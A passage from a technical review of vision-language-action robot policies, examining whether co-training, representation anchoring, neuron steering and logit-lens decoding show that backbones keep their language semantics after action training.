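There is good evidence that a text loss during robot training helps preserve a backbone's ability to answer questions. It is much less clear that the loss preserves the hidden states the robot acts on. The NVIDIA team and Yu and colleagues kept a text loss in all their models.

### How web data enters robot training

The web examples in a co-training batch might train the backbone to caption a photograph, answer a question about it, or give the coordinates of a box around a named object. These examples keep a text loss active, which π0's robot training lacks.

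Co-training on web data goes back to RT-2 in 2023. Brohan and colleagues mixed the web data from their VLMs' original training with demonstrations from 13 robots in an office kitchen, and raised the sampling weight of the robot data to balance each batch. They found that the co-trained policies generalized better than those fine-tuned on robot data alone.

Black and colleagues used web data in both stages of π0.5's training, including extra pictures of indoor scenes and household objects. They report that 97.6 percent of the first stage's examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks, but this figure doesn't show how much was web data because it includes recordings from other robots. Removing the web data made no significant difference to the robot's performance on cleaning tasks in unfamiliar mock homes, but it did make the robot worse at picking out named objects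 from unfamiliar categories. The later ablation by Driess and colleagues agrees with this second result.

The proportion of web data in published training mixes varies widely. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) fills half of every batch with vision-language data. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) settled on one web example for every nine robot examples and multiplied the text loss by 0.02, because raising either value hurt performance on familiar tasks. Wall-OSS-0.5 uses almost the same settings. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that adding vision-language data improved manipulation.

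The clearest evidence on whether co-training preserves answers comes from Lin and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute, who trained 89 policies and tested several of the backbones on standard image-question benchmarks. The backbone trained only on robot actions lost all ability to generate language. The backbone also trained on vision-language data beat the original VLM, PaliGemma 2, on most benchmarks. The gains were largest in spatial reasoning and questions about everyday scenes, as expected, since the added data consisted largely of spatial questions.

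However, robot behaviour sometimes improved without a rise in benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues also trained policies on written descriptions of the robot's own movements. These policies followed instructions better than the robot-only baseline, but their backbones scored no higher on the benchmarks. The best training schedule for this data used the descriptions only in the first phase. The second phase may have removed the policies' ability to write while preserving something useful they had learned from the descriptions.

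*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compared several kinds of added data over the same number of training steps. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting, layouts and wording, image captions raised success from 75.0 to 82.6 percent. Text-only chat data also helped. The paper takes this as a sign that the added data preserves the VLM's representations and doesn't just teach relevant skills. But the comparison measured task success, which almost any second task might improve by keeping the network from overfitting to a narrow set of robot recordings.

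### What the text loss leaves free

The text loss on web data is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{web}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a web image with its question and $y$ is the answer. Robot camera images don't appear in this formula. The loss affects the robot's hidden states only because the same weights process both kinds of input.

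In the two-dimensional example, the state (3, 1) reads as "left", and a 90-degree rotation turns it into (−1, 3), which reads as "up". If robot training applies the rotation only to robot images, a web photograph still produces (3, 1), the model still answers "left", and the text loss is unchanged. If the action expert has adapted to the rotated states, the arm also moves correctly. Both losses are then low, but applying the logit lens while the robot is working gives "up" instead of "left".

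A network could easily tell robot inputs from web inputs. Every robot prompt in RT-2 is a question about what action the robot should take, and many robots have wrist cameras, whose pictures look unlike most web photographs. The two kinds of data are even more separate in the policies of Lin and colleagues, because the action network receives only the hidden states of one special token, taken from the last four layers. Web examples have no actions, so they don't train this token to pass anything to the action network. The token could therefore carry a pure motor code even if the model answered every web question correctly.

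There is also good reason to expect some carry-over, because web photographs contain many of the same cups, drawers and tables, and one shared set of features is probably easier to learn than two. Some recipes also apply a text loss to robot images. For example, π0.5 learns to name the next subtask. In an extension of LAP, Zha and colleagues trained the model to describe in words the movement between two consecutive images, which made the robot more precise. These losses act on the relevant images, but they still constrain only the output and leave the middle layers free to change together.

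A benchmark score is therefore compatible with either kind of internals:

| | Hidden states on robot images decode to fitting words | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| High score on image questions | The VLM's semantics survived on the robot's own inputs | The model answers web questions with features it doesn't use for robot images |
| Low score | The model lost the answer format, or only its last layers changed | Robot training erased the semantics or moved them to other directions |

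Even when the backbone scores well and its states are readable, the action expert may not use what the words describe. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without instructions, and it succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for the same policy with instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the picture alone usually showed what to do. In such a setting, a backbone could represent the instruction perfectly and still raise the robot's success rate by only about three percentage points.

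The same problem affects policies that write out a plan before acting. *Do What You Say* (2025) points out that behaviour cloning doesn't optimize for agreement between the plan and the robot's movements, so the robot may pursue a different subgoal from the one it wrote down.

### Anchor-Align: a loss on the hidden states themselves

Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, constrain the hidden states on robot images directly. Their method, Anchor-Align, needs no web data. They tested it mainly on VLA-Adapter, with a backbone whose language model has half a billion parameters. They fine-tuned the backbone with LoRA and let the action loss's gradient reach it. The full loss is

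$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

For the anchoring term, a frozen copy of the original VLM processes the same camera images and instruction as the policy. The loss is the average squared difference between the two sets of hidden states:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{u=1}^{L} \frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(H^S_u[i,j] - H^A_u[i,j]\big)^2$$

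$H^S_u$ and $H^A_u$ are the states of the trained backbone and the frozen copy at layer $u$. The sums run over all $L = 24$ layers, the $N$ image and text positions, and the $d = 896$ dimensions. Unlike CKA, this loss penalizes rotations. In the example, the average squared difference between (3, 1) and (−1, 3) is (16 + 4)/2 = 10, although the CKA is 1. Anchoring should therefore help preserve the axes that a logit lens depends on, but the paper doesn't apply one.

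The alignment term attaches a word to each movement. Software averages the arm's translation over a chunk and picks the axis with the largest value. If the average is (0.1, −0.4, 0.2), the second axis dominates, and its sign decides between "left" and "right". Chunks with very little movement get no label. The backbone then has to predict the word from its last-layer state $h$ at the end of the instruction:

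$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(W_U^{\text{frozen}}\, W_{\text{proj}}\, h,\; \text{direction word}\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and the unembedding matrix $W_U^{\text{frozen}}$ stays as it was in the VLM. However, $W_{\text{proj}}$ is learned, so it can map whatever directions the backbone uses to those of the vocabulary. A low alignment loss shows that a spatial direction such as "left" is linearly recoverable from the state, but not that the ordinary logit lens, which lacks $W_{\text{proj}}$, would return "left".

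Plain behaviour cloning severely damaged this small backbone. On GQA, a set of questions about objects, their attributes and their positions in photographs, the model lost 94 percent of its original accuracy within 10,000 steps. The CKA between its text-position states and those of the original VLM fell to 0.34 in the last layer. With Anchor-Align, the model kept about 65 percent of its accuracy and its CKA was 0.91, so a similar geometry doesn't guarantee the same answers.

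Dalal and colleagues then tested colour words on a physical arm, using a second policy with a different VLM and a flow-matching head. They trained it to pick up a green mug and then asked for a pink one. After plain behaviour cloning, the robot picked up the green mug in 90 percent of trials. With Anchor-Align, it picked up the pink mug every time but placed it on the plate in only 40 percent of trials. Dalal and colleagues conclude that behaviour cloning had erased colour from the backbone, but the robot's choice can't establish that, since the policy may still represent a colour that it ignores, like the policies that Jiang and colleagues probed.

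They did look inside the smaller backbone with linear probes. Anchor-Align made the recorded action easier to recover than any other method they compared, with a peak $R^2$ (the share of variance that the probe explains) of 0.60. A second set of probes tried to identify which of the six directions the arm was about to move in, using the same state as the alignment loss but without $W_{\text{proj}}$. They trained the probes on one LIBERO suite and tested them on held-out samples from that suite and on another suite with different objects:

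| Direction probe accuracy, percent | Same suite | Different objects |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen VLM | 43.8 | 22.8 |
| Plain behaviour cloning | 86.0 | 21.4 |
| Anchoring only | 70.7 | 28.5 |
| Anchor-Align | 94.4 | 30.3 |

Plain behaviour cloning produced a backbone that could barely answer questions but whose states predicted the arm's direction well. This is what a motor code would look like, although the probe doesn't show whether the direction also decodes to a word. The second column shows that all four models' probes transferred poorly to new objects. Guessing would give 16.7 percent if the six directions were equally common, and even Anchor-Align's probe did only slightly better than that.

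### Does the word have to match the movement?

The alignment term might help because classifying movements is useful training, whatever the labels are. Dalal and colleagues tested this with two controls that kept the anchoring term. One shuffled the six direction words, so that forward movements, for example, were always labeled "right". The other used unrelated words, such as "purple" for forward. They tested the policies on LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO, the latter of which rewords instructions, replaces objects and swaps their positions.

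| Average success, percent | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 61.0 | 85.1 |
| Anchoring only | 68.1 | 87.3 |
| Anchoring with shuffled direction words | 61.4 | 84.9 |
| Anchoring with unrelated words | 63.3 | 85.7 |
| Anchoring with correct words | 71.9 | 90.3 |

The meaning of the words clearly matters, but the paper's comparison of the controls with the full method overstates how much the correct words help. Anchoring without any words is the better baseline. Correct words raised the LIBERO-PRO score by 3.8 points over that baseline, while unrelated words lowered it by 4.8 and shuffled words by 6.7. More than half of the gap between correct and wrong words therefore comes from the wrong words lowering the score.

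The robot's worse performance is some evidence that, in this model, the states that predict words and the states that guide the arm overlap. In principle, $W_{\text{proj}}$ could have learned the shuffled mapping by itself, without changing the backbone. Since the robot got worse, the gradient from the mismatched words probably changed the backbone's states in ways that affected the robot's movements.

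### Co-training with insulation under the same tests

Dalal and colleagues also used VLA-Adapter to rebuild Driess and colleagues' recipe. They mixed one web example with every three robot examples. The web examples were 25,000 image questions from GQA and other sources.

In the representation analysis, the co-trained model (apparently this one) was close to a frozen backbone. It kept the original geometry, but a probe could recover little more about the action than before robot training. The high CKA on robot inputs is some evidence that the backbone stayed readable, since a text loss alone does not guarantee it. But CKA does not detect a rotation of the representations, and the paper reports no GQA score for this model. Such a score would be hard to interpret anyway, because the model had trained on GQA questions.

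To check whether each model's words matched its movements, the team took frames from LIBERO-PRO trials and asked the model which of six directions the robot's hand should move in next. They then compared the answer with the direction the policy took.

| Policy | Task success, percent | Answer matched movement, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 61.0 | 16.8 |
| Co-training with insulation | 48.5 | 14.3 |
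| MolmoAct, another co-trained model | 53.5 | 13.2 |
| Anchor-Align | 71.9 | 78.4 |

A score of 14.3 percent is about what guessing among six options would produce. The co-trained model's answers apparently didn't reflect where its arm was going, as one would expect if the text loss had trained the answers without connecting them to the model's actions. The model also did worse than plain behaviour cloning on LIBERO-Plus, with 72.4 percent success against 85.1.

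But the agreement test can't distinguish a model whose words are disconnected from its movements from one that can't answer the question. Plain behaviour cloning, which had destroyed most of the model's language ability, scored about the same as co-training. The table also omits the original VLM, and a model this small may have been answering at random before any robot training. Anchor-Align's training included nearly the same task, with labels derived from the same six directions, which makes its 78.4 percent less surprising. The match between its words and movements did predict its success in individual trials (correlation 0.51), but Dalal and colleagues don't claim that one causes the other.

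The rebuilt recipe may also not represent the original. Driess and colleagues trained a backbone of about three billion parameters on a large collection of robot data, while Dalal and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller one for 10,000 steps on a narrow set of tasks. Dalal and colleagues themselves suggest that web questions may compete with task details in this setting. They also had more reason to tune their own method than the one they rebuilt. They repeated the comparison between Anchor-Align and its baseline on a three-billion-parameter VLM, and the gains held up, but they left out co-training and reported only success rates.

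Given the probe result, web data may not have caused the low success rate at all. Driess and colleagues argued that insulation makes sense only if the action tokens teach the backbone about movement. If the rebuilt backbone learned almost nothing about movement, that part of the recipe wasn't working, and the low success rate follows from it. Lin and colleagues found that adding FAST tokens to vision-language data made their policies worse at unseen tasks. The problem was smaller with more robot data, so FAST tokens may need a larger dataset than a fine-tuning run provides.

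The experiment still shows that co-training with insulation doesn't automatically tie a model's words to its movements, and that a high CKA score isn't enough to tell whether it has.

### Co-trained models tested through their actions

Few studies report both what a co-trained policy knows and what its hidden states contain. The broadest comes from Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*. They turned 1,720 image questions into a simple robot task, in which a simulated arm answers by placing a cube on one of two pictures. Each question ran twice with the pictures swapped, so a policy that always reaches to one side scores 50 percent. They also trained linear probes on every layer to recover the correct answer. These are some of the results:

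| Percent correct | Vision-language data in robot training | Colours | Emotions | Celebrities | Best backbone probe | Best action-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magma | yes | 89 | 72 | 94 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | yes | 91 | 63 | 68 | 68.0 | 65.0 |
| InternVLA-M1 | yes | 90 | 53 | 52 | not reported | not reported |
| OpenVLA | no | 89 | 48 | 50 | 68.7 | 64.6 |
| SpatialVLA | no | 87 | 47 | 55 | 65.7 | 62.6 |
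| π0 | no | 86 | 51 | 38 | 65.0 | 55.4 |

(The probe columns average over several categories, including emotions and counting.)

All six models could act on colours, but only Magma and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 did clearly better than chance on emotions. Kachaev and colleagues conclude that vision-language data is associated with better use of knowledge, and the averages support this. But the association depends heavily on Magma, and the models also differ in their original VLMs, robot data and architecture.

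The probes tell a different story from the actions. OpenVLA, which had little or no vision-language data in its robot training, held about as much recoverable information in its backbone as Xiaomi-Robotics-0 did. Yet it performed at chance on emotions and celebrities. In most models, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the layers that produce the action. So a policy can keep an answer in its middle layers without acting on it, and a monitor that looked only at the last layers would miss it. (Picking the best of many layers inflates these figures a little.)

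The study also includes a low score that doesn't reflect missing knowledge. Kachaev and colleagues asked the original VLMs in writing whether they saw a certain picture and where it was. PaliGemma scored 47 percent on colours, no better than guessing, but π0, whose backbone started as PaliGemma, scored 86 percent by moving the cube. PaliGemma presumably failed at the format of the question, so its written score is weak evidence of what its hidden states contain.

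No study has compared the same architecture with and without web data by using a logit lens and retrained probes on robot images. Lin and colleagues have already trained suitable pairs of policies and measured their answers. The special token that their action network depends on would be the best place to look, because training on web data is least likely to keep it readable.

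## What do neurons and hidden states decode to after action training?

In at least one robot policy, neurons still promote recognizable groups of words about as often as in the original VLM. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) showed this by projecting value vectors, the fixed output directions of feed-forward neurons, into the vocabulary. This result concerns weights, but researchers know much less about what the hidden states decode to.

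### Neurons before and after robot training

The team drew 10 value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers of PaliGemma and of a policy trained from it, giving 180 vectors per model. They looked for patterns in each vector's top tokens, using the same four-in-30 rule as Geva and colleagues. They called a pattern non-semantic if a shallow rule explained it, such as words starting with the same three letters, and semantic otherwise.

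Both kinds of pattern appeared at similar rates in the two models. One neuron in layer 14 of PaliGemma promoted "mouse", "keyboard" and related words. In the policy, a neuron in layer 15 promoted "strong" and "tough", and one in layer 18 promoted Spanish first names.

The paper calls the policy π0, but its neurons decode to FAST tokens, so it is almost certainly the version of π0 that predicts those tokens and has no action expert. That version had no text loss during robot training, but the word patterns remained. The result is relevant to insulated backbones, which also learn from action tokens, but it can't show what an action expert's gradient does.

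With samples of 180 vectors, the count could also easily miss a difference of ten percentage points between the models if about half the vectors in each had a pattern. Häon and colleagues didn't repeat the random-vector baseline that Geva and colleagues used. They also don't report following the same neurons from one model to the other, so a neuron could have switched from keyboards to first names without changing the rate. They write in their introduction that less than 25 percent of neurons are "rewired" for action prediction, but they don't define the term or explain how they got the number.

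Action tokens made up at least a few percent of the neurons' top 100 tokens in every layer, and their share was largest in the last layer. OpenVLA showed the same pattern. The team concludes that these policies mix reasoning about the task with reasoning about control in every layer, instead of switching from one to the other. However, FAST tokens occupy vocabulary slots that used to belong to rare tokens, and rare fragments such as "accla" and "increa" cluster together in neurons from both models, so some action tokens may rank highly because of the slots they took over. Counting the same slots in the original PaliGemma would show how much of the action tokens' share comes from robot training.

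Häon and colleagues also compared π0 with FAST tokens before and after fine-tuning on DROID's recordings of a real robot arm. They tested whether each token had become more or less common among the neurons' top 100 tokens. Nearly all the most significant changes involved action tokens. Before fine-tuning, the neurons promoted many action tokens at similar rates, but afterwards they promoted some much more often than others.

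The 200 most common tokens in DROID's instructions appeared 1.2 times as often after fine-tuning. Their average z-score was only 1.0, and a single token needs about 2 to count as significant. This hints that words in the input can keep neurons tied to them even if the model never has to output a word. But both models had already gone through robot training, so the comparison doesn't show what the initial robot training did to PaliGemma.

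### Why a neuron can keep its words and fall silent

Neuron $i$ adds $m_i v_i$ to its layer's output, where the coefficient $m_i$ depends on the input. The gradient on its value vector is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i} = \sum_x m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\,\mathrm{FFN}(x)}$$

where the sum runs over all the positions $x$ in the training data. If a neuron never fires on robot data, $m_i$ is zero throughout and the loss leaves its value vector alone. The best-preserved neurons may then be the ones that the robot doesn't use, which could explain the Spanish first names. And because separate weights compute $m_i$, training could make a neuron that promotes "left" fire whenever the gripper closes, without changing its value vector.

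A sum of readable neurons may not be readable. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues matched 36.7 percent of top tokens to a concept when they decoded single value vectors, leaving out function words and punctuation, but only 11.8 percent when they decoded the whole output of a feed-forward layer. A hidden state adds up many such outputs, so patterns in the neurons are a poor guide to what the state decodes to.

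### Steering a robot through its neurons

To test whether the words matter for movement, Häon and colleagues set the coefficients of a chosen group of neurons $S$ to a fixed value $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\text{steered}}(x) = \mathrm{FFN}(x) + \sum_{i \in S} (\alpha - m_i)\,v_i$$

The simulation experiment steered OpenVLA with 10 or 20 neurons whose top tokens suggested "fast" or "slow", at strengths from 2 to 20. Each setting ran 10 times on each of LIBERO's ten long tasks. The "fast" neurons moved the robot's hand 27.73 percent further on average than the "slow" ones, and up to 148.54 percent further. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the range of effect sizes, as printed, starts at −0.091, which suggests that the "slow" neurons produced slightly more movement in at least one comparison. These results don't compare either group with random neurons or with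 no steering.

In another simulation, steering neurons for "up" in the first half of the network moved the hand by an average of 0.007, compared with 0.086 for the second half and 0.098 for the whole network. These displacements are along a Y axis, but the vertical axis in LIBERO's simulator is normally z, so it isn't clear that the hand went up.

The physical tests used π0 with FAST tokens on a UR5, an industrial arm. The team fine-tuned one copy on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket along low, medium and high paths, and another on 120 demonstrations of putting a toy seal on a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. For each concept, the team steered six neurons at a strength of 10 and compared the results with no steering, steering six random neurons, and adding the word to the prompt. Each condition had 10 rollouts.

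Steering towards "low" produced the lowest paths, and steering towards "slow" produced the smallest movements. Steering random neurons had little effect, and putting words in the prompt had less effect than steering towards a concept. But steering towards "high" or "fast" looked much like no steering, so only two of the four concepts clearly worked. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions, while the computer recorded what each steered version would have done. The prompt baseline may also have been weak, because "slow safe place seal on blue plate" is unlike any instruction in the training data.

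Some of the chosen neurons also promoted action tokens; one of the six "slow" neurons had four among its top ten tokens. Raising that neuron's coefficient directly increases the scores of those action tokens, so the arm could slow down without the model using the concept "slow". Repeating the test with only neurons that promote no action tokens would help rule this out.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tried the same method on π0.5, which has an action expert. They told a real arm to "approach the chips" and steered it with six neurons associated with either red or yellow. Over 10 rollouts per condition, the arm didn't consistently move towards the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random neurons. Naming the colour in the prompt worked better.

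This doesn't directly contradict the UR5 result, because finding a colour is harder than slowing a movement down. The two models also turn backbone states into actions differently. In π0 with FAST tokens, the steered states produce the action tokens directly, while π0.5's action expert receives information from the backbone only through keys and values.

Another experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that this route limits the effect of small edits. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many features, only a few of them active at once. Removing single features from π0.5's backbone lowered average success by at most 2.8 points. Removing 16 random active features together lowered it by 16 to 90 points in the first layer, depending on the LIBERO suite. The same removal had almost no effect near the end of the backbone, where an edit can reach the expert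 only through the few remaining layers.

### The same projection in a navigation model

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, compared DualVLN, which guides a robot through buildings, with Qwen2.5-VL, the VLM it came from. DualVLN's VLM outputs arrow symbols or the word "stop", and a separate diffusion-based expert generates the movement. The team examined all 18,944 neurons in each layer instead of a sample, and counted how many had "forward", "left", "right", "stop" or an arrow among their top 20 tokens.

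Direction words remained after navigation training, while arrows and "stop" became more common, especially in the last layers. The team also counted arrows in the original VLM, so arrows that its neurons already promoted can't explain the increase. But "left" and "forward" are common in the instructions that DualVLN reads, so they are among the words most likely to remain. The count doesn't show what happened to words for hazards or people.

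The team also steered these neurons, in only five episodes. Raising the "forward" neurons and suppressing the turn neurons increased forward motion by 3.2 percent and reduced left turns by 19.3 percent and right turns by 0.8 percent. Raising the "left" neurons and suppressing the "right" neurons increased left turns by 7.8 percent and reduced right turns by 3.0 percent. Every change was in the expected direction, but most were small, and the team reports no control that steers random neurons for this test.

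### Decoding π0's hidden states

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, came closer to a logit-lens reading of a policy's hidden states. For each of 30 LIBERO tasks, Li averaged π0's states at the instruction positions over 20 demonstrations. Li then replaced each averaged state from the first few layers with the vocabulary token whose embedding was closest in direction, producing a new prompt for each layer.

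Most of these prompts were unreadable. At the third layer, an instruction about a black bowl on the stove kept "black" and "stove", but nearly everything else became fragments such as "QSize" or unprintable characters. Yet the policy could often follow the decoded prompts:

| Success over 100 trials, percent | Object suite | Goal suite | Spatial suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 98 | 95 | 97 |
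| Blank prompt | 28 | 16 | 23 |
| Blank prompt with the averaged states added | 94 | 82 | 81 |
| Prompt decoded from layer 1 | 92 | 66 | 98 |
| Prompt decoded from layer 2 | 73 | 19 | 85 |
| Prompt decoded from layer 3 | 56 | not reported | 68 |

The averaged states identify the task, since adding them to a blank prompt restores most of the robot's success. But the unreadable tokens aren't evidence of a motor code, because Li didn't decode the same instructions in the original PaliGemma, whose early layers may be just as hard to read. The readable words may just be input tokens that the first layers haven't changed. With only ten tasks per suite, one or two such words may be enough for the policy to distinguish the task.

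Li also showed that a readable word can be misleading. In LIBERO's object suite, the target is always either in the centre or in the top-right corner. Li told π0 to pick up the cream cheese whenever the target was in the centre and the alphabet soup whenever it was in the corner, whatever the target was. The policy still picked up the target in 94 percent of trials, even though the real cream cheese and soup were elsewhere in the scene. When Li moved the targets to new places, success fell to zero. For this policy, "cream cheese" apparently meant "the thing in the centre". A lens that returned "cheese" would correctly report the instruction but mislead a monitor about what the arm was about to grab.

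### The missing comparison

No published study appears to use the logit lens to compare a VLM's hidden states before and after robot training, or to compare insulated and coupled versions of the same policy. Jin and colleagues argue that the lens doesn't transfer to robot policies because these policies output movements instead of words, but they don't test this. The backbone still has an unembedding matrix, so researchers can test the claim by applying the lens.

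A good experiment would start with one VLM and train five policies from it on the same robot data for the same number of steps. Four would learn from FAST tokens, one for each combination of insulated or coupled training, with or without web data. The fifth would follow π0's recipe, with the expert's gradient as the only training signal. Repeating each training run a few times would show how much the results vary by chance.

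All six models would then process the same held-out robot frames and instructions, in the same prompt format. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) used a similar design to study depth perception, with one probe per layer on a matched VLM and VLA. For the lens, researchers would take the ten top tokens at each layer, both for image patches on the named object and for the words of the instruction. They would sort these tokens into words, action tokens and neither. The share in category $c$ at layer $\ell$ is

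$$s_c(\ell) = \frac{1}{10N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\big[t^{\ell}_{n,j} \in c\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of hidden states and $t^{\ell}_{n,j}$ is the $j$-th token for state $n$.

The share of words isn't enough, because even a random direction ranks some words highly. Researchers should also compare how many tokens fit the frame's object or instruction with how many fit those of a different frame chosen at random. If 30 percent fit the right frame and 28 percent fit the wrong one, the lens reveals almost nothing about the scene.

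In ordinary VLMs, the layer at which image tokens start decoding to the right words varies by object. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) found that tokens on a plate decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward, while those on a hat and a bowl decoded to the right nouns almost immediately. A fair comparison between an action-trained model and its original VLM therefore follows each object through the layers of both.

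In π0's design, the action expert reads keys and values that each backbone layer computes from its input, so nothing uses the last layer's output at the image and instruction positions. Jin and colleagues left that layer out of their analysis for this reason. Under π0's recipe, the last feed-forward layer also gets no gradient during robot training, so its neurons would look perfectly preserved however much the rest of the backbone changed.

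Where the lens fails, researchers could use half of the frames to fit a linear map from the policy's states to the VLM's, then apply the lens to the mapped states from the other half. If the lens then produces relevant words, and doesn't when the map is fitted on mismatched frames, the concepts have moved to new directions. Researchers should also try the lens with both the policy's unembedding matrix and the original one.

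The same runs could show whether neurons with readable value vectors still contribute to the model's computation. Geva and colleagues measured a neuron's contribution on a given input as $|m_i|\,\|v_i\|$, the size of its coefficient times the length of its value vector. Comparing these contributions in the VLM and the policy would reveal any neurons whose value vectors still decode to words but that now contribute little. Steering along the decoded directions, with random directions of equal length as a control, would then test whether the decoded directions affect the arm's movement.

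If the backbone becomes unreadable because of the expert's gradient, the share of fitting words should be lower in the coupled policies than in the insulated ones. If action tokens cause most of the loss of readability, the coupled and insulated policies should lose about equally many fitting words, and the policy trained with π0's recipe should keep more.

Some suitable models already exist. The NVIDIA team trained driving and robot-arm policies, varying the expert's gradient and the action tokens separately, but kept a text loss in all of them. Dalal and colleagues have plain, frozen, co-trained and anchored versions of one small backbone, but the co-trained version differs from the plain one in both its data and its gradient path, so comparing them couldn't separate the effects of web data and insulation.

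## How far do the backbone's representations drift, and in which layers?

Representational drift is the change in a backbone's hidden states on the same inputs. In the few robot policies that researchers have compared layer by layer with their original VLM, drift is usually largest in the last layers. It is largest at text positions in π0.5 and at image positions in OpenVLA. No one seems to have published a curve of how drift grows with training length or the amount of robot data. The existing comparisons use CKA and probes, so they can't show whether the hidden states still decode to words.

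### Text moves in π0.5, images in OpenVLA

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, compared three stages of each policy: the pretrained VLM, the VLA after general robot training, and the same VLA after further tuning on LIBERO. They fed all three the same pictures and sentences. At each layer they averaged the hidden states over the image positions, the text positions or both, and computed the CKA between stages. Their drift score is the mean over layers:

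$$\mathrm{DriftCKA}^v(c_t \mid c_a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \mathrm{CKA}\big(H^v_{c_a,\ell},\, H^v_{c_t,\ell}\big)$$

Here $v$ is the choice of positions, $c_a$ is the earlier stage, and $c_t$ is the later one. A high score means little drift, despite the name.

In π0.5 the text states drifted most, which Shi and colleagues interpret as language turning into features for control. In OpenVLA the text states largely kept their geometry, while the image states and the joint average changed. These results fit poorly with the idea that web data and insulation protect language, because OpenVLA had little or no web data in its robot training and has no action expert to insulate the backbone from.

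The measurement has some weaknesses. The sentences followed a neutral template, "A photo of a robot" plus the instruction, so the states may differ from those the policy computes when it runs. The measurement also lacks a baseline with shuffled or random features. Finally, the paper says that the average for π0.5's original VLM excludes the start-of-sequence token, which marks the beginning of the text, but doesn't say whether the averages for the later stages exclude it too. That token attracts an unusually large share of attention in π0.5, and one odd state could skew an average over a short sentence.

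### Which stages of π0.5 were insulated?

The original π0.5 was apparently coupled, but the public weights come from a later version. Physical Intelligence's code and weights repository, *openpi*, describes the released π0.5 as trained with knowledge insulation. However, both openpi and Hugging Face's separate implementation, *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, offer only the flow-matching loss for further training.

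*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) measured gradients under the official recipe for tuning π0.5 on LIBERO and found that they reach all 3.35 billion weights, including the 2.5 billion in the language model. If flow matching is the only loss, the language model's gradients must have come through the action expert, so the LIBERO stage was coupled, with no action tokens or web data to train the backbone alongside it.

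If Shi and colleagues used these public weights, as seems likely, their comparison covers training both with and without the stop-gradient. The losses on text and action tokens changed the VLM into the general VLA while the action expert's gradient was blocked, and the expert's gradient then changed the general VLA into the LIBERO policy. Neither step has a control that differs only in whether the expert's gradient reaches the backbone, so the drift in π0.5's text states is no evidence for or against insulation. In practice, anyone who fine-tunes the released weights with the standard recipe removes the stop-gradient.

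### How the instruction reaches the arm

Shi and colleagues also tested which positions the actions depend on. In an attention knockout, software masks chosen attention links, so that one group of positions can no longer read another. They hid the text or the images from the action positions. In π0.5 they also stopped image and text positions from attending to each other while the backbone processed the prompt. Each figure covers 200 episodes:

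| Success, percent | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing blocked | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5, text hidden from actions | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, images hidden from actions | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5, no exchange between images and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5, no exchange, and text hidden from actions | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
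| OpenVLA, nothing blocked | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA, text hidden from actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, images hidden from actions | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

Hiding the text from π0.5's action positions made almost no difference on three of the four suites. It lowered success on the long suite, but hiding only the instruction's words there left success at 86.0 percent, while hiding only the start-of-sequence and newline tokens cut it to 57.5 percent. The loss of the instruction was therefore not the main cause of the drop.

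Without text, OpenVLA scored zero on every suite. This doesn't show that it depends on the words of the instruction, because the text also includes a fixed template ("What action should the robot take to"). The text also comes after the image, so its positions may pass on visual information.

π0.5 does use the instruction, but its expert seems to get it from the image positions, which can attend to the text. Blocking that exchange cut success on the goal suite from 96.0 to 11.5 percent, although the action positions could still read the instruction directly. All ten goal tasks share one scene, so a robot that attempted the same task every time would score about 10.

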